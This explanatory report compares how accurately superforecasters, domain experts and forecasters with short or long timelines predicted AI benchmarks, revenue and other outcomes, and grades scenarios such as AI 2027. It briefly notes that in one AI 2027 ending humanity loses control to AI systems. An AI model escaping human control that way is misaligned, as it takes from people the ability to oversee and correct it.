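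Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons and could revise their numbers. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more.

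The organisers wanted people to be both accurate and persuasive. They set aside money for bonuses, to pay in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, and had teammates vote on who had given the most useful explanations. A bonus for accuracy about 2100 would motivate nobody, so on the long-range questions participants also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say.

Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger considered this a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final forecasts, because those who stayed changed their minds very little. The shorter-range questions had too few early answers to study persuasion, so the results are based on final forecasts. Participants made the last of these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

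The tournament had 172 questions. By mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the near-term ones had resolved.

### From percentiles to a probability

The institute reports, for example, that superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3% to the score that AI reached on MATH. No participant had to name that probability. They described the range of scores they expected, with a median and percentiles on either side. The institute's summary of the results does not include the conversion, but the standard method is simple. An analyst joins a forecaster's percentiles into a curve F, where F(y) is the probability that the outcome will be y or lower. The probability of a result at least as high as y is then

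P(outcome ≥ y) = 1 − F(y)

In Steinhardt's second post, the tournament's AI experts had a median forecast of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95% for the best MATH score in 2024. A score of 90% is two thirds of the way from 80 to 95, so a straight line between the two points puts it at the 80th percentile (50 + ⅔ × 45). By that estimate, the experts gave a 20% chance to a score of 90% or more. A curve through the same points would give a somewhat different answer.

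On the olympiad question, forecasters predicted a year instead of a score, so the probability is the share of a forecaster's distribution that falls on or before the date of the first gold medal.

If the institute used this method, its figures overrate people who expected too much. Someone certain of a perfect score on MATH would get 100% for "90% or more", although their forecast was 10 points too high. A proper scoring rule for numerical forecasts would penalise that error. The probabilities are therefore a good measure of how much fast progress surprised each group, but they cannot by themselves show which group forecast better.

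### Four surprises in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI questions and reports that both groups gave low probabilities to what happened on all of them. QuALITY is a benchmark that tests understanding of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

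| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, by a factor of between two and four. Large language models improved faster than people expected, and this drove all four results, so a person would have done well or badly on all the questions depending on whether they expected this improvement. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the outcomes were independent. Since they are far from independent, the evidence is worth more than one ratio of about 3 but much less than 65.

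The experts were not bold by ordinary standards. They gave a gold medal at the olympiad by that date an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it about 2.3%. Neither group gave the outcome an even chance on any question.

A group can give a high result more probability either because it expects more progress or because it is less sure and gives a wider range. Steinhardt found that on MATH and MMLU the experts' ranges, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, were narrower than the superforecasters', so the experts' advantage came from expecting more progress. Their ranges may have been too narrow. Steinhardt had almost the same median for MATH in 2024 as the experts, 80.7%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's.

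Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They had not predicted Minerva, and the experts may have heard of it before they answered. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. A participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Knowing what laboratories have recently done helps in forecasting benchmarks, but only for a short time, and it is different from good judgement about where AI is heading.

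Forecasts of AI spending showed the same pattern. The institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* gives median forecasts of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts for the cost of the largest AI experiment by 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, estimated that this cost had already reached $60 million in 2023. In September 2024, before the question came due, Karger expected both groups' forecasts to be too low and the superforecasters' to be further off.

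The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025) examined the chance that AI will help someone cause a biological disaster. Experts and superforecasters again both underestimated AI. This shared error is evidence that the consensus was too low, but it gives little reason to prefer one group to the other.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On two of the tournament's questions about climate technology, the domain experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time the superforecasters were more accurate. The questions were about the cost of producing hydrogen with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air each year.

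| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters were off by 0.7 doublings on hydrogen and the experts by 1.1. On carbon capture, the superforecasters were off by 5 doublings and the experts by 5.9. These errors are at least as striking as the ones on AI, and they are in the opposite direction.

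People who work on a technology may expect a lot from it, either because they know what is in development or because they chose the field for its promise. This could explain both results, since high expectations would have brought their forecasts closer to the truth in AI, where progress was fast, and further from it in climate technology, where progress was slow. If so, the experts' success on AI benchmarks reflects which field they were in as much as how well they understood it.

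The comparison is evidence against a general rule that people who expect faster technological change are better forecasters. It doesn't show that anyone who was right about MATH was wrong about hydrogen, because the AI experts and the climate experts were probably mostly different people.

### Overall accuracy

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that chance could explain. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size separates the 50th and 57th percentiles. Karger had roughly predicted this outcome, telling Rodriguez and Harris to expect a muddled result, perhaps with experts ahead on AI.

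Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. So the two groups' similar scores do not mean that the questions were too random for anyone to do well.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat the institute's two baseline rules, no change and trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a person who departs from the rules usually does worse. But on the MATH benchmark, the best score was about 50% when the tournament ended, so a no-change rule would have missed by more than either group did. The rules' good overall record therefore doesn't show that they forecast AI progress well.

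The median of all participants' forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than a typical individual, which would put it near the 84th percentile of individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

A simple model shows why a median helps and where it stops helping. Write each person's forecast as

forecast = truth + shared error + personal error

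Personal errors point in different directions, so they largely cancel in the median of a big group. Shared error remains however many people take part, and on AI benchmarks it was large. Both groups forecast too low, so pooling them would have produced another forecast that was too low. When everyone in a crowd underestimates the same thing, only someone outside the crowd's usual range can supply the missing information. This is the best argument for listening to extreme forecasters, but nobody can tell from it in advance whether the crowd's forecast is too high or too low.

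### What group results can say about individuals

A group's average forecast of 25% can come from very different sets of opinions. Everyone may have said 25%, or a quarter of the group may have said 85% while the rest said 5%. Only the second group includes people who were far from the consensus and did extremely well. The published averages for the four AI outcomes are consistent with either case. They show that a group with somewhat higher expectations was less surprised, but we would need the individual answers to learn about extreme forecasters.

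Even when bolder forecasts beat cautious ones, the boldest were not necessarily the most accurate. If the consensus is too low by an amount b, a higher forecast is closer to the truth only if it exceeds the consensus by less than 2b. In Steinhardt's first contest, the crowd's forecast on the MATH question was 37.6 percentage points too low, so any forecast between 12.7% and 87.9% would have beaten it. A forecast of 85% would have done so despite being wrong by nearly 35 points. A year later, when the Metaculus crowd was about right, almost any forecast far from it would have lost. On the hydrogen question, forecasts more pessimistic than the superforecasters' would have been more accurate than theirs, up to $10.50.

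When the consensus is wrong by a lot, bold forecasters on one side can easily look good, even if they have poor judgement, and anyone on the other side looks bad. The contests before 2025 show that the consensus was far off on several AI benchmarks, which favoured people who expected rapid progress, but they don't show how much any of those people knew.

The tournament may also have attracted few people from either extreme. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and expected not to enjoy the exercise. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers, but was less concerned about their absence because the participating experts gave answers similar to those in earlier surveys of experts.

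Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar median short-range forecasts. Accuracy on the resolved questions showed no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk, which is unsurprising given how similar the forecasts were. If two people disagree completely about 2100 but give nearly the same forecast for a benchmark two years away, the result cannot favour either of them.

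## Short and long timelines compared in the 2025 survey

The 2022 tournament grouped people by profession, so it could show only indirectly whether people with radical views about AI forecast its progress better. AI Digest's survey for 2025 allows a more direct comparison, because the same people predicted when human-level AI would arrive and forecast five benchmarks a year ahead. Those with short timelines forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those with longer ones.

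### Who answered

AI Digest asked respondents when there would be a 50% chance of "High Level Machine Intelligence" (HLMI). *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) defines HLMI as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's analysis defines it as covering every task, which seems to include physical work and would make HLMI harder to reach.

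Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years.

The median date for AGI in the AI Digest survey was about twenty years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median was 2050 when asked in spring 2026. The definitions of AGI differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that size. Most of the AI Digest respondents would therefore count as extreme forecasters compared with the institute's experts, though almost none would compared with each other.

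### Five benchmarks

AI Digest chose benchmarks with some bearing on whether AI could automate AI research. RE-Bench, built by METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. An AI system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts with, 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution, and more than 1 if it beats that solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath.

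The last column of the table gives the median forecast's skill against the no-change rule, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
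| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, but only slightly on two of those. Steinhardt's forecasters had done far worse on MATH in 2022. Trend extrapolation would have been a harder test than the no-change rule, but FrontierMath was only weeks old when the survey opened, so it had almost no trend to extrapolate.

Respondents made their largest error on Cybench, a hacking test. A few dozen explained their forecasts, and many of them thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Binksmith and colleagues explain that respondents also started from too low a baseline, because the survey materials gave the best score as 35% when the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's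 o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They argued that AI companies train specifically for this benchmark, that its tasks suit models trained to reason at length, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the result slightly puzzling. The benchmark's difficulty may be part of the explanation. All the models Epoch AI has run on it have together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% required a single system to do about as well as all of them combined.

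Two of the outcomes are less firm than they appear in the table. METR's RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the year-end score was for a substantially different test from the one people had forecast.

Only one rough comparison with people outside the survey is available. The crowd's estimate was 0.933 on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), a question about the same RE-Bench score. That is about 0.2 below the outcome, while the survey's median was 0.03 below it. Only 16 people contributed to the estimate, and people involved in the survey had submitted the question, so it is weak evidence of how a more cautious group would have done.

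### The effect of o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario AI 2027, counts 138 people who forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3's announcement was a score of about 10% by the end of 2025. This was roughly 30 points too low, and o3 passed it within weeks. The median forecast made after the announcement was about 50%, which was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect only because it mixed the two groups.

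The later respondents overreacted, but they were still much closer than the earlier ones. Some of their error came from the 24% score, which OpenAI had measured. Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question, gave o3 at most 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting the score to clearly exceed 50% by December and considering even 75% reasonable because about three quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level. AI systems turned out not to solve the problems in order of difficulty. They could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, and they failed on some that should have been easier.

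The reference score for SWE-bench Verified was also confusing. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but the survey's organisers did not accept this figure because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the question allowed one. A respondent who forecast 88% would have a skill of 0.23 against a no-change rule if they started from 71.7%, and 0.73 if they started from 55%.

People's accuracy therefore depended partly on when they answered. If those with short timelines tended to answer earlier or later than the others, the difference in timing could have created a gap in accuracy between the groups or hidden one.

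### Revenue, danger and public concern

The respondents did worse on several questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. AI Digest asked them to forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was nearly twice that, at $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting point explains about half of the error. The survey materials gave total revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at around $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the corrected starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a year.

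Confusion between annualised revenue and total revenue for the year probably explains less. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the full year. Anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate would also have forecast annualised revenue, whatever they thought the question meant.

The error on public concern was in the other direction. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology in 2024. The median forecast was 2% by the end of 2025, but the outcome was about 0.6%. The forecast was only 1.4 percentage points too high, but it missed by 1.7 doublings, a larger proportional error than the one for revenue. Some forecasters predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the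 public.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. In the last category, many respondents had doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but OpenAI's threshold could also be met by a model that gave people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one.

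This last question shows how much a result can depend on who resolves it. OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question unresolvable. By January 2026 the organisers had counted it as a yes. Nobody could resolve the question about a fourth category, persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped that category.

### Scores by timeline

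Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, and compared their scores on the five benchmarks:

| Expected date of HLMI | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Higher scores are better, so the people with longer timelines did slightly better. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of individual scores, gave p = 0.39. If the two groups were equally good on average, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time.

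Epoch AI reports the scores but not the formula behind them. Individual scores on the leaderboard range from about −6 to 2, and both groups average close to zero. This suggests that the formula compares each person with the other respondents, so that zero means roughly typical accuracy. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved.

The two groups were similarly accurate even though their forecasts differed. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath. This helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others, because the outcomes were sometimes above the overall median forecast and sometimes below it. Every forecast above the median was more accurate than the median on Cybench, where the median was 62%, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

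### How much the null result rules out

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that two groups are nearly equal or that the study was too small to tell. The published figures give a rough idea of which applies here. The gap between the means is 0.073, and a p-value of 0.39 corresponds to a gap of about 0.86 standard errors, so

standard error ≈ 0.073 / 0.86 ≈ 0.085

95% confidence interval ≈ 0.073 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or −0.09 to +0.24

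Positive numbers favour longer timelines. Whether these numbers are large depends on how much individual scores vary. If each group had about 200 people, the standard deviation of individual scores would be about 0.085 / √(2/200), or 0.85. The interval then runs from an advantage of 0.11 standard deviations for short timelines to an advantage of 0.28 for long ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with short timelines would beat a randomly chosen one with longer timelines between 42% and 53% of the time.

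This result is fairly precise and rules out a large advantage for short timelines on these questions in this sample. For comparison, members of the public trailed the median participant in the 2022 tournament by 1.82 standard deviations. The actual groups were probably somewhat smaller than 200, because respondents could skip the question about timelines. The lowest scores are also too extreme for a normal distribution, but the medians show almost the same gap as the means, so a few very bad forecasts can't explain the result.

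The calculation accounts for luck in who took part, but not for luck in what happened in 2025. The second matters more because everyone was forecasting the same five numbers. Suppose one group forecasts 35% on a benchmark and another forecasts 45%. If the outcome is 40%, they tie. If a company releases a strong model in the last week of December and the outcome becomes 50%, the group with the higher forecast misses by 5 points and the other by 15. Adding thousands of respondents would not reduce this second kind of luck. Only more benchmarks and more years would, and the five benchmarks here help less than five independent ones because they tended to rise together.

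Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. If the comparison of timelines used the earlier figure, the correction would probably shift the result slightly in favor of the bolder forecasters.

### Too few people with long timelines

The sample limits the test even more, because most people in both groups expected HLMI fairly soon. Half the respondents expected it by 2030 and another 40% between 2031 and 2040, so about four fifths of the "longer timelines" group still expected it by 2040. Only about 10% of the sample, or some 40 people, gave a later date.

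Dividing respondents at 2030 puts someone who answered 2031 in the same group as someone who answered 2080, but in a different group from someone who answered 2030. It would also group Lifland, who at one point had a median of about 2031 for AGI, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A better analysis would use each person's actual date and check whether accuracy rises or falls as the dates get later.

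Timelines are also an imperfect measure of how aggressively someone forecasts benchmark progress. Epoch AI points out that a person can have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think high benchmark scores mean little for real work. Someone in the second group may forecast benchmarks just as aggressively as someone who expects HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil.

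The survey is good evidence against one version of the argument from track record, that the people with the most radical timelines are also the best at forecasting benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about how the whole sample would compare with cautious experts. The respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost any other group, and their median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks. No panel with a median date of 2050 answered the same questions in the same weeks. If one had, and had given much lower forecasts, the AI Digest respondents would have beaten it easily, but people with long timelines might have given similar forecasts for a single year.

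Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks as well as the others did, which weakens the case for inferring a date for HLMI from benchmark accuracy. AI Futures Project observes that a naive reading of the survey would be that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, since respondents were about right on benchmark scores and their median date was 2030. The same reasoning, applied to the respondents with longer timelines, would support a later date.

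### Ranges and overconfidence

Respondents could also give an 80% range for each answer, meaning a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
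| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. The revenue ranges contained the outcome far less often, because many were centred too low and were too narrow to include such fast growth.

The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) launched another reader survey five days before AI Digest's, out of concern about overconfidence. *You should forecast the future of AI* asked readers to write down what they expected. Carlini had noticed that many people hold very confident opinions about AI's future, and thought they would have been just as confident, and wrong, five years earlier. Carlini also thought people easily forget both what once seemed impossible and what once seemed certain to be solved by now. This concern applies to sceptics and enthusiasts alike, whereas comparing people by timeline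 tests only whether one side was closer.

By Carlini's standard, the AI Digest respondents look reasonably well calibrated on benchmarks and overconfident about revenue. But only 35% to 40% of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Each row of the table also depends on a single outcome. If that outcome falls near the centre of most people's ranges, those ranges will contain it even if they are too narrow. Seven outcomes are therefore too few to show that these respondents are well calibrated in general.

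### The forecasters who gave their names

Some respondents with well-known and radical views did very well. AI Futures Project reports the results of its staff who agreed to be named. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who forecast before o3.

The chance that three randomly chosen respondents would all finish in the top 10% is about one in a thousand. These three were not chosen at random, and they work together and share many of the reasons for their forecasts, so their results are closer to one success than to three. Poor results could also have kept people off the list of named respondents if they chose to be named after learning how they did, but not if they chose when they filled in the form.

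Another complication is that Lifland graded a contest in which colleagues took part. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. Most outcomes came from published scores, which leave less room for bias, but some, including revenue and OpenAI's danger ratings, required judgement.

The three staff members gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median respondent expected, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than expected. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they had expected too much progress. Bold benchmark forecasts therefore hurt their scores as well as helping them, and their correct forecasts about public concern were cautious. Their success is better evidence that people who study AI forecasting full-time can beat a crowd of mostly junior enthusiasts than that bold forecasts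 are more accurate.

Cotra, who wrote the bio anchors report, came third. Cotra registered forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later reviewed them in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 scored higher than forecast. Cotra was fairly accurate on OpenAI's danger ratings and somewhat overestimated public concern. Cotra forecast revenue of about $17 billion, but by Cotra's account it was $30.5 billion.

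Cotra first suspected a misreading, having taken the question to be about total revenue for 2025, which was close to $17 billion. But Cotra concluded that the forecast must have come from multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading would have made no difference. The starting figure was probably too low. The same growth rate applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which Cotra would have considered only somewhat too pessimistic.

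Cotra noted that people are usually thought to underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be, whereas Cotra's own forecasts were too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Cotra remembered making the more usual errors in earlier years, but had not registered clear forecasts then. Cotra published new forecasts in January 2026, and within about two months wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the ones on software engineering already looked much too conservative.

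## How AI 2027 and two other bold scenarios have been graded

Some of the best-known radical forecasters have written scenarios that describe how AI might develop year by year, in enough detail for readers to check later. Three that struck many readers as outlandish at first are Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) and "AI 2027" (2025), by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. The scenarios' technical predictions have been fairly accurate, but their predictions about politics and public life have been much less so.

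### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It describes the future Kokotajlo found most plausible, year by year up to 2026. In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots and later lose interest in making the models bigger. They work instead on "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model take notes, call on one another and check one another's work before answering. By 2026, people have AI assistants.

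*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the 35 predictions that its author found for the first three years:

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Just over half of the predictions were entirely right, though the share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The grader also rated how difficult each prediction was, and every clear miss was about something at least speculative in 2021. One of the most impressive hits was the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A reader pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had taken about 3 × 10²⁵, which is within a factor of two.

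These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027. Another reviewer might have graded differently. For example, the grader counted the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, but Clara Collier, who went through the scenario with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, thought companies did train some bigger ones that year.

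In that interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo conceded several misses. His scenario predicted that AI propaganda would spread widely and drive political groups onto separate versions of the internet, which didn't happen. He had also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, and companies to train AI agents on video games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. Scott Alexander, another co-author of AI 2027, adds two errors of timing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI matching people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022, the export restrictions late in the year.

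Some predictions were too cautious. Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and more than a billion now do. The 2025 evaluation also concluded that the scenario underestimated what AI systems would be able to do.

It is hard to say how much better this was than a cautious forecast. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is fair, because a vaguer forecast has fewer chances to be wrong. The nearest comparison is Steinhardt's forecasting contest from the same month, in which the crowd greatly underestimated progress on mathematics problems. But Kokotajlo did not answer the contest's questions, and the crowd did not predict chatbots or assistants.

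### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027, that superintelligence would follow within a few years, and that the US government would eventually take charge of its development.

The argument rests on counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective computation. Aschenbrenner expected the computation used in training to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms to add another half:

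10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10, or tenfold growth a year

That makes a factor of 10,000 over the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2027. Aschenbrenner then added gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, for example by reasoning at length or using tools. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) puts the total at a factor of about 100,000, which Aschenbrenner considered a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

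In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, Delisle (2025) checked the essay's numbers against public data and found that they mostly held up, but warned that the data were noisy. Individual models fell as much as half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, or about six months of progress at the predicted rate of tenfold a year. That rate is also close to the 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data and far above the 3.6-fold that Cotra assumed in the bio anchors report.

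This success counts for less when the baseline is trend extrapolation, which is hard to beat. Aschenbrenner's growth rates were themselves extrapolated from trends, so they could not have beaten it. Their accuracy is still evidence against the view that the trends would break.

By May 2026, Dubach had counted eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight about politics as false. Among the confirmed predictions were that companies would next improve AI by letting it compute for longer before answering, and that electricity would limit the US build-out more than chips would. The false ones included a voluntary merger of AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. Some of the "false" verdicts seem premature, because Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over around 2027 or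 2028.

Other verdicts depend on how a grader reads the essay. Aschenbrenner expected open-source models to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. Chinese developers have since released models that trail the best proprietary ones by only months, so open models have not faded. But the best models are still proprietary, which would satisfy a narrower reading. The essay also sketched AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure by July, but neither did alone.

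### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. In 2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. In March 2027 it develops a *superhuman coder*, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Each system then helps build the next, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, humanity loses control.

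*AI 2027* has carried a note since November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its authors' *modal* year for superhuman AI, meaning the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

A scenario that gives each step its most likely duration tends to predict events too early, because a step can take much longer than expected but not much less. Suppose a scenario has ten steps in a row, and each usually takes two months but has a one-in-four chance of taking eight. Using the most likely durations, the scenario would take 20 months, but the average total is 35 months, and the chance that no step runs late is less than 6%. Even a forecaster who judged every step correctly would usually see events move at little more than half the scenario's speed.

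This is a good reason not to treat a moderate delay as a sign of poor judgement. It also means that readers who took the dates in AI 2027 as a central forecast expected too much too soon.

### How to calculate the pace of progress

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimates

pace of progress = speed of actual progress / speed the scenario predicted

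A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. Once progress reaches the predicted level, the pace is the time the scenario allowed divided by the time it actually took.

OpenAI's valuation is a convenient example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October:

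pace ≈ 2 months / 6 months ≈ 0.33

The interval is so short that small changes to its start and end dates affect the calculated pace. Counting from the start of April to the end of June gives three months instead of two and raises the pace to 0.5.

If AI progress falls short of a predicted level by the deadline, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted one. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace.

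### The result for 2025

AI Futures Project concluded in February 2026 that numerical measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The items behind that figure differ widely:

| Item | In the scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
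| 80% time horizon in coding | One of two trajectories | | 1.04 or 0.66 |

Computing power was mostly on schedule, although the graders doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

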